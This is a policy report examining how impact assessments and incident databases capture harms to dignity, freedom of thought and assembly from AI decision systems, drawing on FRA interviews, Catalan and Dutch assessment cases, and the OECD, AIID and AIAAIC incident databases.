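One way to separate harms to dignity from bias is to imagine the organisation applying the practice equally to everyone. If the practice would still wrong people, discrimination can't be the whole explanation.

This test also applies to the account based on equal standing, because that account requires more than equal treatment. For Waldron, everyone has a high rank. A state that treated all its citizens like serfs would have a perfect impact ratio of 1.0 and still deny them that rank.

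Suppose a man whose wife has just died applies for help with the funeral, and software refuses because the surname on the death certificate differs from the one in its records. The letter gives no reason, the online form has no space for comments, and the woman on the helpline can see only the word "refused". If the software makes this mistake equally often for every ethnic group, a bias auditor will find nothing wrong. But the man has lost more than money, because on Darwall's account he is entitled to demand an answer, and the office has arranged things so that nobody can give him one. A clerk who used a rulebook to avoid answering would wrong him in the same way, but software makes it easy to do this to thousands of people.

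A care home gives each of its 40 residents a talking companion robot and cuts the time staff spend chatting with each of them from 30 minutes a day to 10. This saves more than 13 hours of staff time a day. All the residents get the same treatment, but the home may still have wronged them, depending on details beyond the use of a robot. If the home now treats its residents as a nuisance to be kept quiet, it has wronged all of them. If staff time stays the same and a resident enjoys the robot, it is hard to see what the wrong would be. Professional codes may not help much here. *Dignity in the care of older people* points out that nursing codes demand respect for dignity without saying explicitly what this requires.

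The care home example also shows a weakness in the test, because the answer depends on who counts as "everyone". The home treats its residents alike, but if nobody would leave a lonely 30-year-old patient with a robot, the practice may still discriminate by age.

Software scores an asylum seeker's face and voice for signs of lying while she describes being tortured. Even if the software were equally accurate for every nationality, it would use her face and voice as evidence against her when she most needs someone to listen. A virtual interviewer could make this worse. In *Ethics and Social Responsibility in AI-Assisted Interviewing* (2026), a participant objected that the system "automatically moves on to the next question" when time runs out.

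Asylum officers have to test claims, and this can require painful questions, so not every intrusive test violates dignity. In a 2014 case about men who sought asylum in the Netherlands because of their sexual orientation, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that officials may not accept films of intimate acts as proof, because such evidence by its nature infringes dignity. The same court rejected psychological tests of sexual orientation in 2018, but it relied on the right to private life. An assessor who followed the later ruling could reasonably record the whole problem under privacy.

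A student uses an app to turn a classmate's holiday photo into a fake nude picture. The victims of such apps are mostly women, which makes this a problem of discrimination. But if users targeted men just as often, each victim would still have a complaint, because someone has made their body into a thing for other people's use. Privacy explains only part of that complaint, since the picture reveals nothing true about the victim.

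### The case against dignity

Not every wrong other than discrimination is a wrong against dignity. In a 2003 editorial in the British Medical Journal, the bioethicist Ruth Macklin called dignity "a useless concept" that means no more than respect for persons or their autonomy. According to the President's Council on Bioethics' *Human Dignity and Bioethics*, she argued that the word is at worst a slogan used in place of an argument and is otherwise redundant. People who ask for death with dignity, for example, usually want patients to control their own treatment, and in other cases the word stands in for confidentiality or a ban on abuse. Macklin concluded that medical ethics could drop it "without any loss of content".

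Her argument works quite well on the four cases. The widower needs a fair procedure, the care-home resident needs adequate care, the asylum seeker needs privacy and protection from degrading treatment, and the classmate never consented. An assessor who recorded all this might have nothing left to write under "dignity". The philosopher Michael Rosen raises a similar doubt about the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which says that people are born "free and equal in dignity and rights". He asks what would be lost if it said only that they are equal in rights.

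Others object that "dignity" has too many meanings to guide a decision. *The Concept of Dignity and Its Use in End-of-Life Debates* finds two notions of it in England and France, one based on respect for humanity and the other on respect for autonomy. The first can support a ban on assisted dying, and the second a right to it. Courts have had similar trouble. In 1995 France's highest administrative court let a town ban a show in which customers threw a man with dwarfism, although the man wanted to keep his job. In 2004 the EU's Court of Justice let the city of Bonn ban a laser game that simulated killing on grounds of dignity, although the game was legal elsewhere in the EU. With a term this broad, an assessor could block whatever they find distasteful.

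Including dignity in an impact assessment could let an organisation feel virtuous without changing what it does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schopenhauer and Nietzsche thought that talk of human dignity was popular because it flatters people and makes them complacent. If a company promises to "respect human dignity" on the first page of an assessment, no one could check whether it has kept that promise.

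### Replies to Macklin

The strongest replies describe wrongs that remain even when a person's autonomy is respected. *Human Dignity as a Component of a Long-Lasting and Widespread Conceptual Construct* argues that if dignity were only autonomy, voluntary slavery would not violate it. In the 2014 asylum ruling, the court likewise refused intimate films even from applicants who offered them, because accepting them would put pressure on other applicants to supply their own. Consent matters more in the case of the sexual image. If the classmate had freely agreed to the picture, most people would see no wrong in it, so Macklin's view explains nearly all of what is wrong with it.

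Some people have little or no autonomy to respect. *Dignity as recognition respect*, a paper on gravely ill infants, argues that dignity can extend to people who cannot reason about their own lives. The same argument would apply to the resident with dementia whom the staff mock.

People can also respect someone's choices while treating that person as an inferior. BioEdge (2026) summarises this reply by the philosopher Linda Barclay, who observes that patients, especially poor and homeless ones, are often treated with rudeness and contempt. A nurse could get consent for every injection and still talk about the patient as if he were worthless.

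Macklin could answer that "respect for persons", the other half of her phrase, already covers slaves, infants and despised patients. If it does, it serves the same purpose as "dignity" and is just as vague. *The death of dignity is greatly exaggerated* (2020), a review of the debate, similarly argues that people also use "autonomy" and "respect for persons" loosely and as slogans.

These replies succeed against the claim that dignity is only autonomy. They do less against the charge that the word is too elastic, because they show that it refers to something but not how to apply it. Macklin's challenge is still useful for checking an assessment. An assessor can delete the word "dignity" from an entry and see whether the rest still describes a harm that someone can fix, such as "bereaved applicants cannot find out why the office refused them". If nothing is left, the assessor has only named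 the harm.

### How people experience decisions by machines

Researchers have asked people whether algorithms treat them with respect. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), participants read about an employee whom software had rejected for promotion. One called the decision "impersonal", and another complained that an automated decision had "no sense of negotiation".

In *What algorithmic evaluation fails to deliver*, Chun, De Cremer and colleagues (2024) asked American participants to rate an evaluation for respect and bias on scales from 1 to 5. Higher scores meant more respect or less bias.

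| What participants rated | Number | Respect (AI / human) | Freedom from bias (AI / human) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real job interview, with AI or with a person on Zoom | 197 | 3.91 / 4.61 | 3.88 / 4.39 |
| The AI part or the human part of a real interview that had both, assigned at random | 195 | 3.80 / 4.30 | 3.68 / 3.96 |
| An imagined performance review | 403 | 2.59 / 3.53 | 3.23 / 3.48 |

The gap was larger for respect than for bias every time. In the real interviews, the gap in respect remained when the researchers controlled for perceived bias, but the gap in bias disappeared when they controlled for respect. Their explanation is that people think AI overlooks what is particular about them.

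The statistics can't cleanly separate reactions about respect from reactions about bias. In the first group, the two ratings had a correlation of 0.74, and the respect questions were slightly more reliable, which makes it easier to find a stronger effect for respect. People who had been through an AI interview rated it nearly 4 out of 5 for respect, so most of them can't have felt degraded.

*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) reports a study in which 1,919 American job seekers saw eight pairs of hypothetical hiring systems and chose which one in each pair they would rather face. Involving a human in the decision raised a system's chance of being chosen by about 27 percentage points, almost as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%. A right to have a human review a rejection added 16 points, an explanation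 added 13, and an independent bias audit added only 7.

The researchers also tested why people want a review. Participants valued one about as much when the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants as when it wrongly rejected 30%. If they valued reviews only for correcting mistakes, they should have valued them much more at the higher error rate. The result fits the idea that people value being heard for its own sake, but Wang and colleagues point out other possibilities. Job seekers might doubt that a review would work in a company whose software makes so many mistakes. The choices were also hypothetical, and the reviews required no time or effort from applicants.

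People don't always want a human to decide. Choi and Chao (2024), in *For Me or Against Me?*, ran six experiments with 2,794 people and found that participants thought AI was fairer than a human when a decision went against them. They saw AI as unemotional, and an employee who loses a dispute may well prefer a machine to a manager with a grudge. Reminding participants that AI can be biased reduced its advantage. However, the experiments measured perceived fairness, and a machine can seem both impartial and disrespectful.

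The widower's case is closer to the surveys in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), which asked more than 3,200 people in the US and UK about AI in decisions on social benefits. Benefit recipients were more sceptical than non-recipients, who overestimated how much recipients trusted AI even when paid to guess accurately. A right of appeal raised trust only slightly. An assessor who has never claimed a benefit should therefore ask claimants what they think of the system instead of guessing.

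Less is known about dehumanisation over longer periods at work. *Perceived algorithmic evaluation and job satisfaction among older employees* (Qiu, Cheng and Yi, 2026) surveyed staff aged 45 or over at 12 Chinese financial firms three times, about a month apart. Those who felt more heavily evaluated by algorithms were more likely to say later that their employer treated them as instruments. Only 223 of the original 400 staff remained in the final sample. The survey also measured whether staff felt like instruments only once, so the link may exist because those who already felt that way noticed the algorithms more.

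Machines may also affect how people treat each other. In experiments described by PsyPost, people who watched videos of robots that seemed to have social and emotional abilities became more supportive of harsh workplace practices, such as invasive tracking. Nobody seems to have tested whether a companion robot changes how care-home staff see residents.

### What an assessor could write down

For a decision like the refused funeral payment, an assessor can turn dignity into questions with checkable answers.

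| Indicator | What to record | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The chance to be heard | Whether applicants can add facts before the decision, and how many do | Comments that nobody reads |
| Reasons | Whether the letter names the fact that led to the refusal | A clear reason for a degrading demand |
| Reaching a person | How long it takes to reach someone who can change the decision, and how often they do | A reviewer who agrees with the software out of habit |
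| Felt respect | What applicants say when someone independent asks them | People who have learned to expect little |

Data protection law already covers some harms to dignity. The GDPR gives people a qualified right to human intervention, and to contest the decision, when a decision about them is fully automated. The right may not help if a clerk clicks "confirm" on every refusal, because the office can then argue that a human decided.

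If the office refuses 1,000 applications, 100 people ask for a review, and the reviewers change 2 decisions, the software may be very accurate, or the reviewers may be rubber-stamping its decisions. To find out which, someone who can't see the software's answers would have to decide a sample of the cases again. Applicants are unlikely to spot the difference themselves. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, job seekers only slightly preferred a system in which a human saw every application to one in which the AI rejected people first and the human never saw those applicants.

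These indicators also work only when there is a decision to explain or appeal, and the care-home resident may never have received one. Her assessor could instead record how many minutes of human company she gets before and after the robot arrives, and whether she can send it away. For the asylum interview, an assessor could usefully list the evidence that the system will never collect, even from someone who offers it. The classmate has no dealings with the company behind the app, so an explanation or appeal would come too late. That company needs to consider whether the app should be able to make such pictures at all.

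Whether people feel respected is the easiest indicator to manipulate. *When algorithmic managers fail to fulfill their promises* reports two experiments, with 258 and 248 employees, on software managers that break promises. Employees saw a broken promise about something like pay as less unfair when the software had human-like traits. A benefits office could probably raise its survey scores for respect in the same way, by giving its software a name and a sympathetic voice, even if a widower still could not reach anyone able to correct a wrong surname.

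## What published rights assessments contain

Few organisations publish their assessments, so the broadest evidence of what they consider comes from the interviews in FRA's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025). FRA, the EU's rights agency, interviewed 38 people in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Twenty-six were practitioners at providers, deployers or organisations that were both. The other 12 were experts, such as academics and staff of human rights bodies.

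The interviews covered asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. The systems included reading tests for young children, tools that rank job applicants, and police software that estimates whether a report of theft is false. FRA also held short interviews and small focus groups with 18 members of the public, six each on education, employment and policing.

### What the practitioners assessed

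None of the practitioners' organisations assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They concentrated on data protection, technical performance and legal or business risks, and some also tested for bias. Much of this was informal. One asylum authority treated it as an "unspoken premise" that its software did not compromise the right to asylum. A provider said it had not developed internal guidelines because its customers had shown too little interest in fundamental rights.

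The interviews took place between summer 2024 and early 2025, before the AI Act required anyone to carry out a FRIA. But the GDPR already required DPIAs, which are supposed to consider people's rights in general. Mantelero, Guzmán and colleagues (2025) observe in *Model FRIA (Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment)* that organisations often do this part badly, so a legal duty to consider every right has evidently not been enough.

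One police force may even have used privacy to decide whether to do an assessment at all. An expert told FRA that the force had not assessed its software for detecting false reports because it believed the software processed no personal data. Another expert said that it did. Either way, the software could still lead police to treat an honest burglary victim as a liar.

Practitioners also overlooked the rights closest to their own work. Nobody in education mentioned the right to education, nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence, nobody in employment mentioned the right to engage in work, and nobody in public benefits mentioned the right to social security.

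FRA interviewed only five practitioners in education and three in law enforcement. Even if half of all law enforcement practitioners would name the presumption of innocence, three chosen at random would all fail to name it one time in eight.

All 20 practitioners across the four fields missed the most obvious right, which makes the pattern more convincing than it is in any single field. If one in five practitioners would normally name that right, the chance that none of the 20 would is about 1% (0.8²⁰). This calculation assumes a random sample and independent answers, but FRA had trouble finding interviewees, and some of them discussed the same system. However, people who agree to talk to a rights agency are probably more aware of rights than their colleagues, so practitioners in general may be even less likely to name the right.

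What counts as naming a right also matters. FRA credits the education practitioners with naming the right to an effective remedy, although they only alluded to it, for example by saying that some parents might not have understood the information about the software. Several also acknowledged that the software could misjudge a child's reading. That comes at least as close to naming the right to education, but FRA did not credit them with naming it.

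Some practitioners may therefore have understood the danger without connecting it to a right. That would be less serious than it sounds, since a FRIA need not name any article of the Charter. But these practitioners treated misjudged readings mainly as a problem of accuracy or bias, whereas an expert also described the consequences for a teacher who receives wrong information for a long time and a child who is labelled a poor reader.

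### More awareness of discrimination

The interviewees in FRA's previous study of this kind, *Getting the Future Right* (2020), knew about privacy and data protection, and to some extent about discrimination. In the 2025 study, many more interviewees raised discrimination, including every practitioner in education and most of those in public benefits. The two studies interviewed different people in partly different countries, so the rise is an impression and not a measured trend, but it fits the attention that biased software has received since 2020.

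One employer had measured bias by gender and age. It told FRA that the results had raised awareness but had not led to any new process or policy.

Audits did not always settle whether a system was biased, either. A prison service that used software to predict prisoners' behaviour said two audits had found no bias in the variables. An expert said the same system appeared to give Roma prisoners systematically higher risk levels. Both claims could be true if the audits checked the individual variables but not the scores that prisoners received.

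Practitioners' measures against harm were even more narrowly focused than their concerns. FRA's overview lists eight measures for privacy and data protection, such as anonymising training data; eight for equality, such as regular bias tests; and 17 that apply to any right, such as staff training and clear instructions. No other right has its own heading. Practitioners relied heavily on human oversight, but a teacher who checks a reading score can correct a misheard word without considering how a year in the lower group would affect the child.

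The members of the public had similar concerns. Parents worried about children with dialects or stutters, and jobseekers worried about bias and the use of their data. Some went further. One parent feared that AI would enforce a standard way of speaking, and one jobseeker did not want to talk only to a computer. Consulting the people affected may therefore identify some of the missing harms, particularly harms to dignity, but nobody in these small groups seems to have raised freedom of thought or assembly.

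### Twenty-four rights in five tables

For each field, FRA tabulates the rights that practitioners mentioned and adds others that experts or the agency considered relevant. Each article of the Charter counts as one right in the totals below.

| Field | Practitioners interviewed | Rights they named | Added by experts | Added by FRA | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asylum | 6 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 14 |
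| Education | 5 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Employment | 4 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Law enforcement | 3 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 14 |
| Public benefits | 8 | 9 | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| All fields, without repeats | 26 | 9 | 3 | 12 | 24 |

The nine rights that practitioners mentioned are private life, data protection, non-discrimination, equality between women and men, the rights of children, the rights of older people, the rights of people with disabilities, good administration, and an effective remedy. Five of the nine concern equality or the position of a particular group. FRA counted allusions as mentions, so nine is a generous count.

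A field with a high count can also have an important gap. Practitioners named eight of the nine rights in the table for education, which makes it look like the best-covered field, but they did not name the right to education.

Twenty-six of the 50 Charter articles that set out rights appear in none of the tables. Many of these, such as the right to marry, have little to do with the systems FRA studied.

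### Thought, assembly and dignity in the FRA study

Practitioners named none of the four harms that this report follows.

| Harm | Where it appears | Who raised it | Example given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom of thought (Article 10) | Tables for employment and law enforcement; text on public benefits | FRA | Discrimination based on belief or religion |
| Freedom of assembly (Article 12) | No table | Nobody | None, though protest appears under freedom of expression |
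| Dignity (Article 1) | Tables for asylum, law enforcement and public benefits | Experts and FRA | People treated as instruments or objects |
| Epistemic autonomy (no article) | No table | One expert, in passing | Systems that "limit people's autonomy" |

Article 12 is missing from all five tables, but FRA lists one effect on assembly under freedom of expression. It warns that surveillance could lead prisoners to stop expressing opinions or protesting peacefully. For employment, FRA lists a related right, collective bargaining and action (Article 28), because workers might not know about a system or understand it.

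The choice of systems explains most of why the article on assembly and association is missing. None of the systems monitored a public square, mapped a campaign's supporters or ranked invitations to a march. FRA chose them partly because it could find people to interview, and it planned a separate report on police use of remote biometric identification, which includes facial recognition. Assembly and association still had some relevance, because a tool that ranks job applicants could screen out union members, but it would be unfair to treat the omission as a serious oversight.

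Freedom of thought is different, because several of the systems dealt directly with what people think or feel. One assessed job applicants' "cognitive, social and emotional competencies". Another searched the transcripts of asylum hearings for information to send to the security authorities. People often seek asylum because of their political opinions, and an applicant who knew about the search might be afraid to explain them fully. A deployer of this system dismissed the danger by saying that individuals "rarely incriminate themselves".

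FRA does not list Article 10, which covers freedom of thought, for asylum. For employment, law enforcement and public benefits, its example each time is that AI might discriminate directly or indirectly on grounds of belief or religion. Non-discrimination already covers this harm, so FRA names freedom of thought without analysing what is distinctive about it.

The agency does better on mental harm. It suggests that software for assessing prisoners could affect their mental integrity, which Article 3 of the Charter protects. Some manipulation might reasonably count as harm to mental integrity. But an assessor guided by the tables would still have no reason to ask whether a prisoner loses privileges because of an opinion rather than anything the prisoner did.

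Dignity appears in three tables but not in the one for employment, although a tool that scores strangers' emotional competencies seems a more obvious threat to dignity than one that transcribes conversations with benefit claimants. The examples for law enforcement and benefits are very general. They mention that a system might turn people into instruments or objects but don't describe how this software would do it. The asylum discussion is more specific because it cites the EU court's objections to questions about sexual practices and to tests of sexual orientation.

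### A Catalan university's dropout predictor

Completed assessments show what people wrote down, rather than what they remember and choose to mention in interviews. The Catalan data protection authority (APDCAT) has published four, which its *Model RIA* describes as real cases. They cover education, worker management, cancer treatment and a voice assistant for older people. None of these systems monitors crowds or political activity. In their account of the method, however, Mantelero and colleagues use video surveillance of protests as an example of AI that can affect freedom of assembly.

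The platform in the education case predicts which university students will drop out, so that tutors can help them. It uses school records, enrolment forms, marks and personal circumstances, such as whether a student has a job. The assessors report that they analysed all the rights in the Charter and concluded that the system could affect four. They gave reasons for each and changed the design during the assessment. The table lists each right with a relevant design change.

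| Right | Harm that the assessors recorded | Related change or safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Dignity | Loss of autonomy if AI decides alone; pressure on students and damage to how they see themselves | Students no longer see a colour showing their risk |
| Private life | Constant monitoring of academic performance | Only tutors see all the information |
| Data protection | Large-scale profiling | Anonymised training data, no health data and a separate DPIA |
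| Non-discrimination | Repetition of past bias; relevant factors left out | Teachers see only figures for the whole class, so they do not unconsciously stigmatise weak students |

This assessment is careful, and its treatment of dignity is better than anything the practitioners told FRA. The assessors identified a concrete harm, that a red mark on a screen could make a struggling student anxious, and removed the screen. The original colours would also have been confusing. In the Croatian translation of the case, yellow covers a dropout risk between 20% and 60% and red covers anything above 50%, so a student at 55% would qualify for both.

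The assessors also considered the right to education and ruled it out, because the system did not restrict access to education. That reading is narrow, since the system could make a student's education worse without restricting access to it. A student whom the software wrongly marks as safe might get less of a tutor's time, and one whom it wrongly marks as likely to leave might be advised to take an easier course.

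In the same document, Mantelero and colleagues explain that some effect on the students' privacy was acceptable given the benefits for the right to education. If better predictions can improve a student's education, wrong ones can presumably damage it, but the assessment included only the benefit.

The assessors considered the omitted right and gave their reason for leaving it out. For freedom of thought, assembly and every other right outside the list, the reader has only their general statement that they looked at the whole Charter, and cannot tell whether they discussed how constant monitoring would affect what students dare to write.

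Some of the other answers are thin. When asked who might be affected, including vulnerable people, the assessors wrote "students". They answered "not applicable" to two questions, one about the most important rulings on the rights involved and one about existing procedures for assessing effects on rights and involving stakeholders. Mantelero and colleagues chose to publish the cases as the participants wrote them rather than polish them into models of good practice, which makes the cases more useful as evidence.

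Data protection officers usually did the first analysis. They then discussed it with a FRIA specialist and experts from the other participating organisations, and reviewed it again at the end. According to Mantelero and colleagues, people with the right background can complete a first round in two or three meetings of three hours each. That is little time for such a wide subject, but it suggests that cost alone would not stop a university or a bank from doing the work.

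### Scoring a missed march

After identifying the rights, a Catalan assessor scores the risk to each one. The assessor rates how probable the harm is and how many of the people exposed to the system it could reach, and combines the two ratings into a likelihood. The assessor also rates how grave the harm is and how much effort it would take to overcome, and combines these into a severity. Likelihood and severity together determine the overall risk to that right. Every scale has four levels, from low to very high, and the assessor repeats the scoring after adding safeguards.

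The scale for effort works well for familiar harms. Its examples are lost time and irritation (low); extra costs, fear and stress (medium); financial loss or worsening health (high); and lasting illness or death (very high). It is much harder to apply to the hospital porter who stays away from a march because of police cameras. One competent assessor could rate the harm low or medium because the porter missed one afternoon's protest and felt some fear. Another could rate it very high because the march will never happen again, and the top level is for harm that people cannot overcome.

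The measure of exposure can also mislead when a harm depends on how many people take part. If cameras deter 5% of marchers, the assessor might rate exposure as low because few are affected. That rating ignores the effect of lower turnout on the march itself.

More detailed examples could reduce these problems. Assessors of a camera system could agree beforehand to treat a missed protest as irreversible and to count everyone who might want to attend as exposed. The published cases contain no precedent for this.

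### Myanmar and the platform reports

Some assessments cover a whole company's effect on a country. In 2018 Facebook published an assessment of its effects on human rights in Myanmar, which it had commissioned from the consultancy BSR. The consultants visited the country twice and spoke to about 60 people. They found that some users were using Facebook to incite violence offline, and Facebook accepted that it had not done enough to prevent this. More than 700,000 Rohingya fled the country between August 2017 and the assessment's publication.

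The assessment was late, but it was right to examine Facebook's overall effect in one country. An assessor who examined each ranking algorithm or moderation tool separately could have judged each acceptable and missed their combined effect in a country where many people relied on Facebook for news. The same scope would suit an assessment of lost epistemic autonomy across a population.

Human rights assessors usually deal with the most severe harms first, and in Myanmar they understandably began with threats to life. As a result, harms such as self-censorship may get less attention in the places where people have the most reason to be afraid.

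The EU's Digital Services Act now requires something similar every year from very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess the systemic risks of their services and publish reports, the first of which came out in late 2024. The law covers any negative effect on fundamental rights but singles out seven rights: dignity, private life, data protection, freedom of expression, non-discrimination, children's rights and consumer protection. A platform that assesses only these seven will cover dignity but not freedom of thought or freedom of assembly.

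Platforms must also assess effects on civic discourse and elections, which gives them a place to record some harms to whole populations. A platform could discuss there how its ranking system treats calls to protest. It could also cover that subject under expression, as FRA did for prisoners, so counting how often the word "assembly" appears in these reports would understate what platforms consider. The list of risks in a report can also overstate what it covers, since a report may list elections and discuss only false information about polling stations.

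Platforms may remove confidential information from assessments before publishing them, so a reader cannot always tell whether a short passage reflects a short analysis.

### Does a list of rights help?

Several of FRA's interviewees wanted a checklist or template, and one said it would help them consider risks they might otherwise overlook. By contrast, DigiMed's *FRIA model* (2025), a summary of the Catalan project, lists avoiding "a long checklist" among the project's achievements. The Catalan assessors did much of their thinking in discussion with specialists, who can supply what a short form leaves out. A small school with no specialist might need a longer form.

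FRA's interviewers sometimes prompted people about particular rights, which is a crude test of what a list of rights would do. One deployer of AI in education agreed that children's rights were relevant. A practitioner in public benefits agreed that other rights might be affected but did not know enough to say more. A provider of dialect-detection software saw no risk to the right to asylum, but later said that the software's evidence could influence the asylum decision. Prompting got these people to consider a right, at least briefly, but did not give them the knowledge to analyse it.

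Utrecht University developed the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA) for the Dutch interior ministry in 2021. Gaumond and Régis praised its list of more than a hundred rights. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) reports on 15 pilots in which facilitators took government organisations through the questionnaire, normally in five hours. Between three and twenty people attended each session, including people with legal, technical and ethical expertise.

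Participants, including those who had been sceptical, liked the exercise more than they had expected to. Many valued hearing how colleagues in other roles had made their decisions. One organisation said the exercise had revealed problems it needed to deal with beyond the project.

Even with the list, some organisations could not tell whether their algorithm affected a fundamental right, and they wanted a quick scan to find out before they committed to the full process. One suggested starting with the section on rights so that it could skip the rest if no right was involved. Straatman and colleagues reply that all the sections are connected. A team can't easily judge which rights its software affects before it has worked out what the software does to people.

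Organisations also wanted help judging how severely an algorithm affected a right and knowing when an answer was complete. An assessor needs both skills to deal with an unfamiliar harm. Some organisations planned to run the questionnaire themselves in future, while others thought they would still need an outside facilitator.

In some pilots, the participants concluded that the algorithm affected no fundamental right but found ethical problems serious enough to take back to the people in charge. Straatman and colleagues warn that a test of rights will not automatically catch such problems. They do not describe the problems, so readers cannot tell whether these were harms outside the Charter, as harms to epistemic autonomy can be, or harms to rights that the participants had read too narrowly. The Catalan assessors' treatment of education shows that assessors can read a right too narrowly.

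The pilots cannot show how much the list itself contributed, because every organisation had both the list and a facilitator. The organisations were also volunteers. The ministry first invited only municipalities, then opened the pilots to other organisations because too few applied. A better test would give many similar teams the same description of a system, give half of them a list of rights as well, and compare the harms each team found. The participants' complaints about the Dutch questionnaire's length and unclear wording apply to the version before the 2026 revision.

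### How the questions divide up the rights

The way a form groups rights may matter as much as how many it includes. An early proposal for the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights, put freedom of thought, conscience, assembly and physical liberty into one question. An assessor examining software that helps decide whether to detain asylum seekers would answer yes, because detention takes away physical liberty. The assessor could then complete the question with a good paragraph about detention, without considering freedom of thought or assembly.

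A "no" would be just as uninformative, because someone assessing the call centre's software for detecting resentment might think of prisons and protests, see no connection, and rule out all four rights at once.

The Council of Europe's AI committee adopted a non-binding assessment method in November 2024. It covers democracy and the rule of law as well as human rights, which could help assessors identify diffuse harms, such as a thousand schools depending on the same AI tutor. Whether assessors consider such harms will depend on who uses the method, since a single school still has little reason to.

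FRA's advice has a similar imbalance. FRA sets out detailed questions on privacy and data protection, equality, and effective remedies, and says that assessors should always consider these. For other rights, it tells them to assess any that are relevant to the system and refers them to its tables. FRA has good reason to emphasize the first three groups, since they come up in almost every case. But a hurried deployer will probably answer the detailed questions and leave the other rights for later.

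A company that helps organisations assess AI offers a more promising approach. One of its staff told FRA that its form covers about 50 fundamental rights, and that it first asks what the system does and where, so that it can exclude irrelevant rights. If the form also required a one-sentence reason for each excluded right, covering the whole Charter would take perhaps two pages. The ECNL-led draft that requires reasons for every risk level comes close, but that requirement doesn't cover rights the assessor decides not to rate.

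The Catalan case suggests that such sentences would be worth writing. "The system does not limit access to education" takes a few seconds to write and gives a reader a specific claim to dispute. An assessor could still write fifty empty sentences, but a supervisor could challenge those more easily than a blank space.

### How few assessments are public

The four Catalan cases are a small fraction of the assessments that organisations have written. Mantelero and colleagues left out other cases because of confidentiality, including some in which the assessment significantly affected the design. They expected to publish more later. In the Dutch pilots, the researchers anonymised the feedback and did not report which rights each organisation had discussed.

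That is a pity, because the Dutch pilots are a better place than the Catalan cases to look for discussion of freedom of assembly. Two municipalities brought algorithms for enforcement and public order, and the military police brought one for security. The completed questionnaires might show either that these teams discussed demonstrations at length or that nobody mentioned them.

Even a random sample of four assessments would reveal little about a right that comes up only occasionally. If one assessment in five discussed freedom of assembly, there would be a 41% chance that none of the four did. The published cases are not a random sample, and they could understate or overstate how often rights are left out. Organisations that publish are probably more careful than average, so what they omit is likely to be missing elsewhere too. But they may also withhold assessments of the systems that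 raise the most serious questions about rights, and with them the fullest discussions.

The EU database of FRIA summaries will only partly fill this gap. FRA points out that the public will not see the summaries for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. Systems used in those fields include police cameras at a march and software that processes asylum seekers' speech.

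## What incident databases capture

Organisations use impact assessments to predict the harms an AI system might cause, and usually keep the results private. Incident databases are public and record harms that have already happened, so they could reveal kinds that assessors overlook, such as damage to dignity or to freedom of assembly. But the main databases draw mostly on news stories, so they probably omit harms that no journalist hears about.

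### Three databases

Volunteers submit news articles, and sometimes court filings or social media posts, to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and human editors decide what to include. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 5,866 submissions. 123 named people had sent 84% of them, an average of about 40 each, and most contributors seem to find incidents by reading the news. The database's contents therefore depend heavily on what a fairly small group of people happens to read.

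The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a largely automatic monitor of AI incidents. Language models sort clusters of news articles into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and irrelevant stories. The software processes four days of news at a time, so it can record an article that appears a week late as a new incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases from 2025 in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries, but only three separate cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem.

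The AIAAIC repository, short for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies, has the broadest scope. It covers simple algorithms as well as AI, accepts research reports and legal documents, and includes longer-running "issues" as well as single incidents.

The OECD monitor is by far the largest of the three. It held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards when Mengesha and colleagues checked, and *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) later put the total above 17,000. The AIID had 1,366 incidents in March 2026 (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026, *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*) and has since passed 1,600. The latest figure found for AIAAIC, from 2024, is more than 1,500 incidents and issues.

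These totals don't show how many people were harmed, because the OECD monitor can split one event into several entries and a single AIID entry can cover thousands of people.

### What counts as an incident

The AI Incident Database (AIID) defines an incident as an event in which AI allegedly played a part in harming or nearly harming people, property or the environment. This sets a low bar for evidence, since an allegation is enough, but it still requires an event.

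The OECD's definition, as quoted in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), is wider. It includes circumstances and series of events, and AI may cause the harm indirectly. The harm can be an injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, damage to property, communities or the environment, or a violation of human rights or of laws that protect them. This definition covers police cameras that deter people from marching, but the monitor includes such a harm only if there is a news story about it. Its reliance on news therefore excludes more harms than its definition does.

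AIID editors can also label an incident using a scheme from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The scheme has four conditions: someone or something suffered the harm, there was a harmful event or issue, an AI system was involved, and the harm is directly linked to the system's behaviour. The last condition would be hard to meet in the case of the hospital porter who stays away from a march because of the cameras, since the porter made the decision. If a thousand schools come to depend on one AI tutor, it is hard to say who suffered the harm.

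Official reporting in the EU will cover less than the OECD's definition does. Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- serious harm to property or the environment; or
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights.

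The last item could include harm to dignity or freedom of assembly, but only if someone has broken a legal duty. Lawful camera surveillance that deters one in twenty people from joining a march would not qualify, nor would a chatbot that gradually weakens its users' habit of checking facts. Mengesha and colleagues complain that the definition excludes many harms that people would ordinarily call serious.

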